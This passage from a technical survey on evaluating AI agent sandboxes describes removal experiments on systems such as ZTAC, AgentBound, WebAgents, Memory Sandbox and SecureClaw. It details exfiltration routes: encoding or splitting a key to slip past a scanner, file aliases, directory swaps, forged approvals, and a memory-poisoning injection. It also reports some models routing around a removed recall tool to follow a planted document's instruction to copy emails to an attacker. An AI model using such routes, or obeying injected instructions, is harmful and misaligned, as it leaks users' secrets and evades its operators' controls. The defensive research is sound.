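| Invalid | The attack did not run properly, or the logs are incomplete | None |

A request held for review needs its own class, separate from blocked requests, because a tired reviewer may approve it. Counting it as blocked before the reviewer decides could overstate how much the sandbox stops.

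Invalid trials can make a broken system look secure. Bounite and Iklassov found runs in which the model server rejected every request and the benchmark reported a 0% attack success rate. *PocketAgents* (2026), which tests agents that defend a network, excludes runs that the model's provider rejected before the agent started. A tester should repeat invalid trials where possible and compare configurations only on attacks that had valid trials in all of them.

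*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much the classes affect a result. The researchers ran 94 commands that their system should have denied. The tool or shell denied 57, the approval step stopped 4, and the agent refused 5. Another 10 could not run in that installation, 11 ran without effect, and 2 were inconclusive. The remaining 5 had an effect, but only one, which silently deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, was a clear escape.

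They counted 66 of the 94 commands as tests of the sandbox, so the escape rate was 1 in 66. Dividing by all 94 would have counted the agent's refusals and commands that never ran as sandbox successes. The escape produced no error message, so a test oracle that checked only for denials would have missed it.

### Why a refusal earns the sandbox no credit

When a model refuses, the sandbox receives no harmful request, so the trial doesn't test how the sandbox would handle one. The refusal may also disappear if the model or prompt wording changes, and it would not stop an attacker who has compromised the runtime.

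*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences on a small test system, with 360 attack trials for each pair. No attack succeeded against either pair. The first pair combined a gate, which required a recorded confirmation for risky actions, with limits on each action's parameters. The model proposed the harmful action in about half of those trials, and the defences stopped it every time. The second pair combined a warning in the prompt with a keyword filter. In those trials the model proposed the harmful action 23% of the time, mostly without the details needed to carry it out. The first pair's result is evidence about the gate, but the second pair's result depends mostly on how one model behaved.

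Recording attempts separately from successes makes this difference visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which tests a gateway with 15 models, records both whether a model made the dangerous call and whether the gateway blocked it. It counts an attempt if the call appeared in any of five runs, so its figures describe the worst case, not the average.

Detecting a refusal from text can be unreliable. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it has no tool call and contains an apology or a policy phrase, or if the provider returns a content-filter flag. The tool-call condition matters because a model can refuse in words and still act. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found a refusal in 5–28% of the attacks that one benchmark scored as successful. A tester should therefore check the outsiders' logs first, then look for a denied request,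 and only then consider whether the model refused.

If the model refuses an attack, the tester can still test the sandbox by scripting the request and sending it through the same runtime. The refusal stays in the results as a finding about the model.

### Twenty attacks on two layers

In an invented test of the running example, the file layer hides the SSH key but leaves .env readable. The network layer permits only the approved web service, where outsiders can read what the agent posts. Twenty scripted attacks each try to send one secret by one route, and all of them succeed when there is no defence.

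| Secret and route | Attacks | Succeed with both layers | Succeed without network layer | Succeed without file layer | Succeed without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .env to the approved service | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| .env to an unknown server | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| SSH key to the approved service | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| SSH key to an unknown server | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 |

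The full system stops 18 attacks and lets 2 succeed. Removing the network layer raises the number of successful attacks to 10, so that layer was needed to stop 8 attacks. Removing the file layer raises it to 8, so that layer was needed to stop 6. Removing one layer at a time therefore accounts for only 14 of the 18 stopped attacks.

The other four attacks try to send the SSH key to an unknown server. Either layer can stop them on its own, so removing just one lets none of them through. A developer who only removed one layer at a time might conclude that neither matters for these attacks, but removing both would let all four through.

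The pair removal makes it possible to count them. The interaction measures how much the effect of removing one layer depends on whether the other is present:

$$20 - 10 - 8 + 2 = 4$$

Removing the network layer lets 8 more attacks succeed when the file layer is present and 12 more when it is absent. The difference of 4 is the number of attacks that removing one layer at a time did not reveal.

The formula gives the right count here, but a total can hide attacks that cancel each other out. Suppose a local relay with internet access listens on a loopback port and a Unix-domain socket. The network layer blocks the port, the file layer hides the socket, and an attack tries both. Removing either layer lets this attack through, so it contributes $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. It would cancel out an attack that either layer could stop on its own. The tester should therefore record the outcome of each attack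 in each arm, as well as the totals.

Every attack also has to run in every arm. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a plan to test each removed layer with only the scenarios relevant to it, and leaves the full study to future work. This saves time but can miss overlaps between layers. If the four attacks above ran only when the file layer was missing, the tester would know that something else had stopped them, but not what it was.

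The number of arms grows quickly. Four layers need 12 arms: the full system, the undefended system, four single removals and six pair removals. An attack that any one of three layers could stop would still fail in every pair removal but succeed against the undefended system. The tester could therefore try removing three layers at once for the few attacks that remained unexplained.

### Allowing for chance

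If a scripted attack gives the same result every time, a single change from blocked to successful when a layer is removed shows that the layer was necessary to block it. A live model may behave differently on each run, so some changes will be due to chance.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş use the exact McNemar test, which counts only the attacks whose outcome changed between two arms. If removing the layer had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The probability that eight changes would all go the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or about 0.8%. For six changes it is about 3%.

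Bounite and Iklassov use a stricter rule to account for details such as the seed. They run each arm again with a second seed and measure the share of attacks whose outcome changes. They credit the defence only if, under both seeds, the difference between the arms is larger than the sum of the two arms' shares.

Suppose a new seed changed one outcome in each arm of the 20-attack test. The network layer's effect compares two arms, so it could shift by up to 2 attacks, far less than the effect of 8. The interaction between layers uses four arms, so it could shift by up to 4, which is enough to erase an interaction of 4. Overlap between layers is therefore harder to establish than the effect of one layer, and scripted attacks are the easier way to show it.

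### Legitimate tasks in every arm

The two pairs of defences in Yin's experiment were indistinguishable by their attack results, but they differed on legitimate tasks. The agent completed all 20 tasks with the pair that included the gate and none with the pair that included the prompt warning.

In the running example, suitable tasks are fixing the failing test and posting a build report to the approved service. The oracle should check that the agent made the test pass without deleting it, and that the report arrived. It should also count the requests held for review, since a person must handle each one.

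Running these tasks in every arm shows which layer causes a problem. If the failing test can't load .env under the full system but can when the file layer is removed, the file layer is responsible. If the task also fails with no defence, the fault is in the task, the model or the runtime. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audited a benchmark that reported many false rejections for an undefended agent. The figure had to be a measurement error, because a system with no defence can't reject anything. The benchmark had counted the model's inability to produce tool calls as over-blocking.

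### Floor effects

If no attack succeeds in any arm, the test can't show whether a layer stopped anything. Experimenters call this a floor effect, because the success rate is already zero and can't fall when a defence is added. In the two-layer test, a model that refused all 20 attacks would give an interaction of $0 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 0$. Layers that don't overlap would also give zero, but here the result contains no information about the layers.

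A floor can also affect just one layer. *MutMem* (2026) tested defences against poisoned entries in an agent's memory by adding one defence at a time. With no defence, the system selected poisoned entries for 94 of 100 targets. The first defence removed all of them from the results, which left nothing for the last defence to withhold, so the paper gives no estimate of the last defence's effect. Removing the first defence while keeping the last would have tested that effect.

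One way to avoid a floor is to choose a model and an attack that leave room for a difference. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) did this when testing labels that tell the model where a piece of text came from. It used the model and attack whose results varied most between agents. The model always refused the attack under one agent, but the attack got through 90% and 95% of the time under the other two. This choice makes an effect easier to see, but the effect may be much larger for a hand-picked pair than for a typical one. Scripted attacks avoid the problem when testing only the sandbox.

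### What zero successes can establish

Suppose the full system stops every attack in $n$ independent trials. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were $p$, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no successes in 24 trials, the limit is 11.7%, so the system could still let through one such attack in nine. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 trials without a success.

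*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, reports that its policy gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and gives an upper limit of 1.58% for the rate of unsafe actions. The formula above gives 1.24% for the same number of trials. Most of the difference arises because the paper uses a two-sided Wilson interval.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Running one deterministic script 24 times repeats a single result, and near-copies of an attack add less evidence than the same number of distinct attacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped their 25,000 prompts by similarity, found 21,807 distinct groups, and then rechecked their comparisons at the group level.

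Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the suite. The formula assumes that attacks are drawn at random from a fixed population, but an attacker looks for one that works. If the tester had left out the two attacks that send .env to the approved service, the full system would have stopped all 18 remaining attacks. The formula would give a limit of 15.3%, but an attacker who used the missing route would succeed every time. Repeating the same 18 attacks would lower the limit without making that route any safer.

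### Scales that rate a mechanism's strength

Another way to assess a sandbox is to rate how hard each of its mechanisms is to bypass. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a taxonomy of seven layers for this purpose. The taxonomy's page, georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, lists the layers as compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The page labels the taxonomy version 1.0, pending community review.

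Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The sandboxed process can ignore the rule | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the rule, and an operator can change it | A proxy that receives all redirected traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt |
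| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a longer guide to the same scheme, counts exfiltration as "addressed" if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. The invented sandbox could meet this threshold with kernel rules for files and connections and a proxy that holds the agent's credentials. Two of the 20 attacks would still succeed because the policy permits every step they take. The score doesn't reflect this because it measures only how firmly the sandbox enforces its policy.

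The taxonomy also scores combinations of products by taking the higher score at each layer. For example, georgebuilds gives Claude Code a credential score of 1 on its own and 3 with a sandbox called nono. This method assumes that the stronger mechanism covers the same processes and secrets as the weaker one. An attack test on the combined system could check that assumption.

Conversely, a removal test can overrate a weak layer. Suppose every attack in a suite uses an ordinary web client that follows the proxy settings. The proxy would block the attacks and removing it would let them through, so the test would classify the proxy as necessary. The strength scale gives those settings only a 1, so the tester knows to add an attack that ignores them.

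TechRadar notes that nearly every entry in the data for *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* was inferred from documentation rather than from tests, and the taxonomy calls such scores preliminary. The project offers a program that runs inside a sandbox and checks what it can reach. The program can't assess the credential layer if no secret is present, so a planted canary would be useful here too.

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* is a similar tool that, among other checks, searches the file tree for Unix-domain sockets. A tester could use its report to find routes that the attack suite missed. Neither tool removes layers, so if a route is closed, the tester can't tell from the report whether one layer or two closed it.

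## Removal experiments with scripted attacks

Commey's evaluation follows much of this procedure. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against a complete system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), and repeated them with defences removed. Commey designed ZTAC to handle a compromised runtime, so a script can replace the model. Two other teams also removed layers, one from a sandbox for tool servers and the other from a runtime for downloadable agents.

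### How ZTAC handles a request

ZTAC runs the agent in a cell, a group of processes inside a Seatbelt sandbox. The cell can load system libraries, read its own signing key and connect to one Unix-domain socket, where the broker listens. It cannot open the project's files, make network connections or start other programs. The agent's file reads, commands, web requests and model calls all go through the broker.

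The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. **Authenticate.** The broker checks the request's signature, which identifies the cell, and refuses a request it has already seen.
2. **Resolve.** It works out which file, program or endpoint the request would actually reach.
3. **Decide.** It applies the policy to that file, program or endpoint, and allows the request, denies it or marks it for review.
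4. **Gate.** It holds a marked request until a person approves it.
5. **Execute.** It carries out the request.
6. **Record.** It adds the outcome to a signed log. For a permitted request, it also writes a log entry before acting.

The second stage addresses what Commey considers the shared cause of many exploits against coding agents: a check approves a name, but a later step uses a different object. In the running example, a file with a harmless name might be a link to .env. A rule that looks only for the name .env would miss the link. ZTAC follows the link, applies the rule to the file it points to, and confirms on opening that it has reached the same file.

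Approvals have a similar weakness, because the file behind a name can change after a person approves the request. ZTAC therefore ties each approval to the resolved object. Each approval works once and expires after ten minutes.

The broker starts programs such as git and Python in another sandbox (the program sandbox), which it generates from the same file rules. These programs can use most of the workspace but cannot reach the network or start further processes. When the agent asks the broker for .env, the default policy holds the request for review. The program sandbox instead blocks a Python program from opening .env, because a running program cannot ask for approval.

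### The attacks and the five configurations

The test project closely resembles the running example. It is a small Python project whose .env file holds a database password and an access key. An SSH key is in a home directory outside the project, and a second cell has private files of its own. Every secret is a canary. Local servers stand in for an approved web service, an endpoint that requires approval, an endpoint that redirects elsewhere and an internal service that the agent may not use. They log every request in full.

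Each attack has an oracle that checks files, server logs or the project's history and ignores the broker's reply. Some attacks leave a file for the developer's own tools to run later. For several of these, the oracle runs the tool outside any sandbox, as the developer would. For files that need an interactive editor, it only checks that the harmful content is where the editor would read it.

Only 10 of the 74 attacks aim at exfiltration. About 20 try to read something protected, and the rest try to change files, run forbidden code or misuse another agent's authority. The last column counts the exfiltration attacks separately, from Commey's results for each attack:

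| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Held for review | Exfiltration attacks that succeeded, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 10 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 9 |
| Tool allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| ZTAC's broker without the agent sandbox | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 2 |

The tool allowlist checks paths, git commands and host names as text. The command sandbox confines the programs the agent starts but not the agent itself. Those programs can read anything on the machine, but they cannot use the network or write outside the workspace and a temporary directory. Commey modelled the sandbox on those in deployed coding agents but did not run those products.

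Adding the command sandbox stopped ten more attacks. In each, either a program tried to act outside the workspace or git would have run a planted command. The sandbox did not stop a program from reading the SSH key. It also had no effect on the eight attacks that leave a file for another tool, since that tool runs outside the sandbox.

The gap between 56 and 2 partly reflects the choice of attacks. Eleven of them target signed requests or approvals, which the simpler configurations do not have, so these attacks succeed there by default. Some of the 11 would have little relevance on a machine with one agent and no approval queue. Without the 11, the allowlist and command sandbox still let 45 of 63 attacks through.

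Ten of Commey's 74 attacks recreate the mechanisms of publicly disclosed incidents. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and the allowlist with the command sandbox stopped four. Full ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

### What the agent sandbox stops

Removing the agent sandbox while keeping the broker raised the number of successful attacks from 2 to 12. The ten additional successes were the ten attacks in which the agent's process acted directly instead of asking the broker. These attacks included reading the SSH key, opening its own network connections, approving its own pending request and truncating the log. The number of successes among the other 64 attacks did not change.

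This pattern follows from the design, because the two layers guard different routes. The agent sandbox permits only the socket, so its other rules don't apply to requests sent through it. A direct attempt to open a file or connection bypasses the broker. Neither layer can therefore make up for the loss of the other. For example, even careful broker rules about .env don't protect that file if the agent can open it directly.

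All ten direct attacks require control of the agent's process, so in this suite the agent sandbox is necessary only against a compromised runtime. An attacker who can only inject text has to act through the runtime's tools, which in ZTAC all call the broker.

Commey did not run the opposite test, with the agent sandbox in place and a broker that approves every request. Nine of the ten direct attacks should then stay blocked. The tenth, which tries to forge an approval, should succeed because the broker would approve its request anyway. Most of the attacks that are not direct should also succeed. Those results would confirm that the agent sandbox by itself only determines which route a leak takes.

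### The two attacks that still succeeded

Both remaining attacks sent the access key to the approved web service. One encoded it, and the other split it across two requests. No request contained the key in a form the broker's scanner could recognise. The sandbox, the broker's destination rule and the scanner all worked as designed.

The test measures only the last step of the leak. ZTAC holds direct reads of .env for review, so an attacker would first need to get the read approved or find a copy of the key that no rule protects. In a full attack, the file rules would sometimes stop the attacker before the last step.

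The same gap appears when a model makes the requests. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) found that approving a destination was not the same as approving the data sent there.

Commey suggests tracking data from a sensitive read to an outgoing request, or ensuring that no cell has both sensitive data and a way to send it. ZTAC only partly supports the second remedy, because an operator can give each cell different tools, but the list of permitted endpoints applies to every cell that uses the same broker.

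### What the other removals reopened

Commey ran 14 more versions of ZTAC, 12 with one defence removed and two with a pair removed. For comparison, the table also shows the result of removing the agent sandbox.

| Removed defence | Attacks that now succeed | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sandbox | 10 | Act without asking the broker |
| Approval step | 18 | Carry out requests that a person should have reviewed |
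| File rules in the program sandbox | 7 | Read .env from a program, or plant files for other tools |
| Resolution of file names | 5 | Reach protected files under other names |
| Signature check | 3 | Pose as another cell, or alter its requests |
| Strict endpoint matching | 3 | Reach a forbidden service through an approved host |
| Replay check | 2 | Reuse an old request |
| Program sandbox | 2 | Misuse git to run a command or read an outside file |
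| Scan of web addresses and headers | 2 | Send the key in a part of the request that the broker no longer scans |
| Link between an approval and its object | 2 | Use an approval after its object has changed |
| Extra restrictions on git | 1 | Change the project's git settings |
| Step-by-step opening of file paths | 0 | |
| Ban on starting processes | 0 | |
| Program sandbox and git restrictions | 5 | Run commands through git, or misuse its access to files |
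| Step-by-step opening and process ban | 1 | Swap a directory while the broker is reading from it |

The seven attacks that reopened without the file rules are directly relevant to the running example. In that version, Python still ran in a sandbox with no network, but a program could read the whole workspace, including .env.

The last two rows of the table show measured overlap between layers. Removing the git restrictions reopened one attack and removing the program sandbox reopened two, but removing both reopened five. Either defence alone stopped the other two attacks. One of these is the directory-swap attack, in which a program left running in the background redirects a path between the broker's check and its read. Commey repeated it ten times in each version, and it never succeeded with either defence in place but always succeeded with both removed.

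Single removals alone are not enough to show that the path-opening code is useless. Liu (2026) warns against drawing such conclusions in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, which reports 16 scripted removals on a runtime that checks an agent's authority before each tool call. Seven removals let no additional attack through, but for six of them, the result of a separate test aimed at the missing check did change. The seventh removed the audit log, which records requests but does not block them.

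### How Commey removed the approval step and the program sandbox

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ask researchers to report what they choose to do with a removed stage's inputs. That choice explains the largest number in Commey's results and one of the smallest.

To remove the approval step, Commey let every request that needed review go ahead, and 18 previously blocked attacks succeeded. Denying those requests instead would also have removed the reviewer, but would probably have let no further attack succeed. Six of the 18 attacks were attempts to misuse or forge an approval, and these succeed without defeating any check once nothing needs approval. The other 12 are better evidence that the review matters, and include four ways of reading .env under its own name or another.

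The same arm also indicates how much full ZTAC depends on its reviewer. Nobody answered the held requests during the attack trials, which left 14 attacks waiting. With the approval step removed, 13 of them succeeded and another defence blocked the last one. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore raise successful attacks from 2 to about 15. ZTAC shows the reviewer the resolved request, so a request for a harmless-looking link appears as a request for .env. Commey did not study how real reviewers respond.

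This experiment probably makes the program sandbox look much less important than it is. When the sandbox is off, the broker refuses to run Python, because no check of a command's text can make a general-purpose language safe. More than a dozen attacks need Python and failed in this arm because it never started. The arm therefore compares the sandbox with a ban on Python. The ban is safer than no sandbox but less useful, since the number of legitimate operations that worked fell from 43 to 35 of 46.

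Because of these choices, the experiments can't show which defence stopped some of the attacks. Full ZTAC blocked or held 72 attacks, and 23 of them did not succeed in any arm that removed a defence. At least eight of the 23 rely on Python. Others run into basic rules that Commey never removed, such as the rule that keeps file requests inside the workspace.

### Which layer stops each exfiltration attack

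Commey's detailed results also show which defence each of the ten exfiltration attacks depends on:

| Attempt | Result in full ZTAC | Removal that lets it succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process opens its own connection (two attacks) | Blocked | Agent sandbox |
| A Python program opens its own connection | Blocked | None tested |
| The agent posts to a host that is not on the list | Blocked | None tested |
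| The agent uploads to an endpoint that requires approval | Held for review | Approval step, or strict endpoint matching |
| The agent sends the key in the body of a request | Blocked | None tested |
| The agent sends the key in a web address or header (two attacks) | Blocked | Scan of addresses and headers |
| The agent encodes or splits the key (two attacks) | Succeeds | |

The agent sandbox is necessary to stop two of the ten attacks. Blocking Python's connection most likely depends on the program sandbox, but the experimental arm that should have shown this banned Python, so it could not confirm it. The comparison of simpler configurations supports this explanation, because adding a command sandbox to the allowlist stopped this exfiltration attack and no other.

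The upload leaks data if either strict endpoint matching or the approval step is removed, because neither defence covers for the other. The approval-only endpoint shares a host with an approved one. With loose matching, the broker treats permission for the host as permission for everything on it. Without the approval step, the broker identifies the endpoint correctly but sends the data anyway.

The broker stops most of the remaining attempts by checking where each request goes and what it contains. A stronger sandbox would not stop these attempts, because the agent sends the requests through the socket it is supposed to use.

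### Flaws in ZTAC itself

While building the attack suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had not detected. Seven were confusions between names and objects, the problem ZTAC was meant to solve:

- An approval covered the text of a request, so it stayed valid after the file behind the name had changed.
- An approved commit could include changes that the agent had added after the review.
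- A directory could change between the broker's check and its read.
- A program could prepare a file in an ordinary directory and then give the directory a protected name.
- A rule could miss a new file whose name differed from the protected one only in capital letters.
- A file's name could become part of the sandbox's own rules, because the broker copied it into them without marking it as plain text.
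- A program could read .env through a second name that the broker would have held for review.

The eighth flaw broke a legitimate command. A setting meant to make git safer stopped it from showing changes to text files. The workload had not exposed this because it only used git to produce a summary. Commey fixed all eight flaws, along with three gaps of other kinds.

So an earlier version of ZTAC could have passed every attack then in the suite while leaving .env readable. Commey added tests for these flaws to the suite or the workload after finding them, so ZTAC's final score partly measures success against problems Commey had already fixed. Attacks that someone else wrote and withheld from Commey until the system was final would be better evidence. Commey acknowledges that the suite cannot be complete and that extending it kept turning up new aliases for protected files.

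### The cost in completed work and time

Commey tested 46 single operations, such as editing a file, running Python tests or making a web request. Full ZTAC completed 43, with eight requests for approval that a simulated reviewer always granted. The allowlist completed all 46, with or without the command sandbox.

The three failures were starting another process from Python, creating a virtual environment (a private set of Python packages for one project), and reading environment settings from a Python program. The last closely resembles the failing test in the running example.

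Longer tasks failed more often, because one failed step ends the task. ZTAC completed four of seven workflows. It failed on a build that starts other processes, a workflow that creates a virtual environment, and one that uses an unsupported form of git commit. Many real projects need at least one of these, and builds that start other processes are especially common.

The failed operations and workflows come from the rules on programs, above all the ban on starting processes. When an agent sends everything through a broker, adding the agent sandbox stops ten more attacks and breaks none of the tested tasks. The broker completed 43 operations and four workflows with or without the sandbox.

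The delays are small for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. An empty request to the broker takes 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication takes about 3.6 of those, mostly to save a record to disk so that nobody can reuse the request. A short Python program takes 26 milliseconds instead of 8. Sharing a broker among many agents would be harder, because it handles one request at a time and can do at most about 300 small file reads per second.

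Commey measured all of this with scripts and a purpose-built client on a Mac. Nobody has yet reported adapting an existing coding agent to run in a cell, which would mean replacing its tools with calls to the broker.

### AgentBound and the SSH key

ZTAC's file rules and network rules are spread over several components. A test of AgentBound, the permission system for tool servers, separates the two more simply. Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tries to read an SSH key and send it out, and ran it in three modes:

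| Mode | Reads the key | Sends the key out |
|---|---|---|
| Native, with no sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Network access blocked | Yes | No |
| Full sandbox, with access to the key file blocked | No | No |

The network rule was enough to keep the key on the machine even though the server had read it, so the file rule was not needed to stop this attack. The file rule still reduces the risk, because the agent could pass the key from this server to another that can send it out.

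The experiment lacks a fourth mode, with the key file blocked and the network open. This mode should also prevent the leak, because the server would have nothing to send. If it did, the experiment would show that either rule alone can stop the attack, as with the attacks on the SSH key in the invented example of 20. The published modes show this only for the network rule.

Bühler and colleagues also tested 14 servers from two public collections of malicious or vulnerable tool servers. AgentBound stopped two that had switched to an unapproved internet address. It did not stop a server whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment tool was allowed to make payments. It also could not stop an attack on a database that the server was supposed to use.

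AgentBound prevented nine attacks in total, which Bühler and colleagues describe as all those that targeted system resources and exceeded the granted permissions. This shows little more than that the sandbox enforced its policy. How much a user gains depends on how narrow the policy is, and the test conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote the permissions by hand or checked them, and a tester granted them at run time. A user who gave the map server access to any address would not have been protected against the address change.

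The sandbox added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup. After that, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and about half that on Linux.

### WebAgents: removing checks from the runtime

Checks inside a runtime are easier to switch off one at a time than parts of an operating system. Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, switched off such checks one at a time on a larger scale. Their system lets a user download an agent as a signed package that lists the tools and data the agent needs. The user's runtime decides which of these to grant, fixes those decisions in a plan, and checks the plan again before starting the agent.

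They wrote 61 templates for breaking these rules and generated 716 violations from them. They also ran 295 matched controls, which followed the same steps without the violation. The full runtime blocked every violation and accepted every control. They then disabled one group of checks at a time and ran the whole suite again:

| Removed checks | Violations of the matching kind | Share still blocked |
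|---|---|---|
| Package contents and signature | 191 | 48.7% |
| Trust in the publisher | 14 | 14.3% |
| The user's permissions | 34 | 47.1% |
| Compatibility with the package's needs | 85 | 76.5% |
| Second check of the plan | 55 | 30.9% |
| Control of model and tool calls while the agent runs | 80 | 30.0% |
| Validation of outputs | 196 | 17.9% |
| Limits on resources | 61 | 18.0% |

The control of model and tool calls is the closest of these to a broker. Without it, 56 of 80 violations got through, including calls to tools the user had not approved. The checks also overlapped, since removing the second check of the plan also let through 16 violations of the user's permissions, mostly cases where consent was invalid or had expired before the agent started.

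The runtime still accepted all 295 controls in every version, so it was not blocking everything. This result does not show how often the runtime would wrongly refuse ordinary work, because the controls were built to match the violations.

Many of the 716 violations are variants of one template, so there were fewer than 716 independent attacks. Some removals also left related checks in place. For example, when Fenoglio and colleagues removed output validation, the runtime still rejected replies that were not in the required data format. These remaining checks may have blocked some violations, so the table's percentages do not measure the risk of having no such check at all.

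The results also provide no evidence about an operating-system sandbox, because the tests simulated models, websites and other services and ran the checks inside one trusted runtime. Fenoglio and colleagues describe them as tests of contract logic, meaning whether the runtime follows its own rules about packages and permissions. In the running example, they would cover an agent that asks the runtime for a tool it was not granted, but not an attacker who has taken over the runtime and opens .env directly, which is the case where ZTAC's agent sandbox changed the outcome.

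### How often a model would try

A scripted attack always makes its request. The chance of a leak from a real agent also depends on whether the model makes it:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Scripts measure only the last factor, and only for the attacks in the suite. An attacker can choose the encoded key, which got through in every version of the system, so ZTAC's 2 successes in 74 do not mean that an attempted attack has a 3% chance of working.

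Models differ widely in how likely they are to attempt an attacker's goal. Liu put hostile content into tasks for two models. The content reached gpt-6.1-sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal, so its sessions did not test the controls. With no controls in place, deepseek-v4-pro carried out the attacker's goal in four sessions, and in one of them it posted a secret to a web page.

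Commey used scripts to separate failures of enforcement from the reliability of prompt injection. However, a script follows a fixed plan, while a model whose request for .env is refused might look for the password in a log or write a program to search for it. Commey's suite contains many such routes as separate attacks, but none of its scripts switches routes in response to a refusal.

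## Removal experiments with a language model in the loop

Unlike Commey's scripts, a language model can look for another route when one is blocked. A test with a live model also shows whether the agent still finishes its task under each defence. But an attack may fail because of how the model behaved, not because the layer under test stopped it.

### A second route to the same instruction

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* studied an attack that passes through an agent's long-term memory. The agent could save and recall notes, search a small collection of documents and send email, all through simulated tools. Each run had four sessions, and the test program erased the conversation after each session before the next began. In the first session, the agent read a planted document that presented copying emails to the attacker as a compliance rule, and it saved the rule as a note. Two ordinary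 sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked for a status email, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent a copy to the attacker.

The defence, called Memory Sandbox, removes the tool that recalls saved notes. Despite its name, it is a form of capability projection, because it shortens the agent's tool list and leaves the operating system alone. The study then varied which tools were missing from the last session, using two OpenAI models:

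| Tools in the last session | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1-mini | Successful attacks, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| No recall | 0 of 95 | 74 of 99 |
| No recall and no list of saved notes | 17 of 99 | 45 of 100 |
| No recall and no document search | 0 of 173 | 0 of 285 |
| None of the three | 0 of 194 | 0 of 253 |
| Recall present, but it always reports that nothing is stored | 0 of 85 | 0 of 210 |

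Without the recall tool, GPT-5.1 often searched the documents again, found the planted one and followed its instructions. The logs contain a document search in the last session of all 74 successful runs. Removing the search tool as well ended the leaks. A script that only tried the recall tool would have missed this route and made Memory Sandbox look like a complete defence.

The same thing could happen in the running example. If a rule hides .env but the agent can search a log that contains the same password, a model that fails to open the file may well find the password in the log.

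Keeping the recall tool but making it return nothing also stopped every attack, and neither model searched the documents in any of those 295 runs. GPT-5.1 apparently looked for a substitute only when the tool was missing, not when it returned nothing. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş similarly found that the way they removed their classifier changed the result. Returning nothing is probably a fragile defence, though, because a model could still use the search tool.

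The comparison between 74 of 99 and 0 of 285 is sounder than the one with the undefended row, because both figures come from the same data collection. However, a bug kept the text of the attacker's rule out of the agent's memory in those runs, so they are better evidence about the document route than about the memory route.

That bug had reversed the conclusion of an earlier version of the paper. In that version, the undefended agents leaked in only one of 184 runs, so Memory Sandbox appeared to make attacks more successful. In a separate check on GPT-5.1, the undefended attack succeeded in all 10 runs with the bug fixed and in none of 10 with the bug put back.

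Models other than GPT-5.1 also took the second route. Memory Sandbox stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models that ran locally, but three models on Amazon's hosting service bypassed it in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs by going back to the planted document.

### Defences that need the model's cooperation

Another arm of the same study kept every tool and added a system prompt instruction forbidding the agent to act on email rules from memory. GPT-5.1 followed the instruction in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini ignored it in all 50. An ablation with only one of these models would have made the instruction appear either to stop every attack or to be useless.

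Network rules apply whether or not the model follows its instructions. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that they did more than prompt-level defences to stop an agent from leaking data.

### SecureClaw without its reference IDs

Ma and Schmid tested two protections that do not rely on the model's cooperation. SecureClaw's reference IDs keep protected text away from the agents, and its execution boundary lets only a trusted executor carry out external actions. They removed each protection, and then both, on a small set of tasks from AgentLeak. Each version ran 24 tasks with an attack and 24 without:

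| Version | Leaks in messages between agents, of 24 attacked tasks | Leaks through shared memory, of 24 attacked tasks | Leaks on the 24 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SecureClaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No execution boundary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No reference IDs | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The leaks returned when the reference IDs were missing, with or without the execution boundary. This fits the design, because messages between agents never pass through the executor.

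The last column shows that data can leak without an attacker. Without the reference IDs, the agents leaked protected data in 4 of 24 ordinary tasks, apparently just by passing on what they had read. A defence that looked for hostile instructions would have found none in those tasks.

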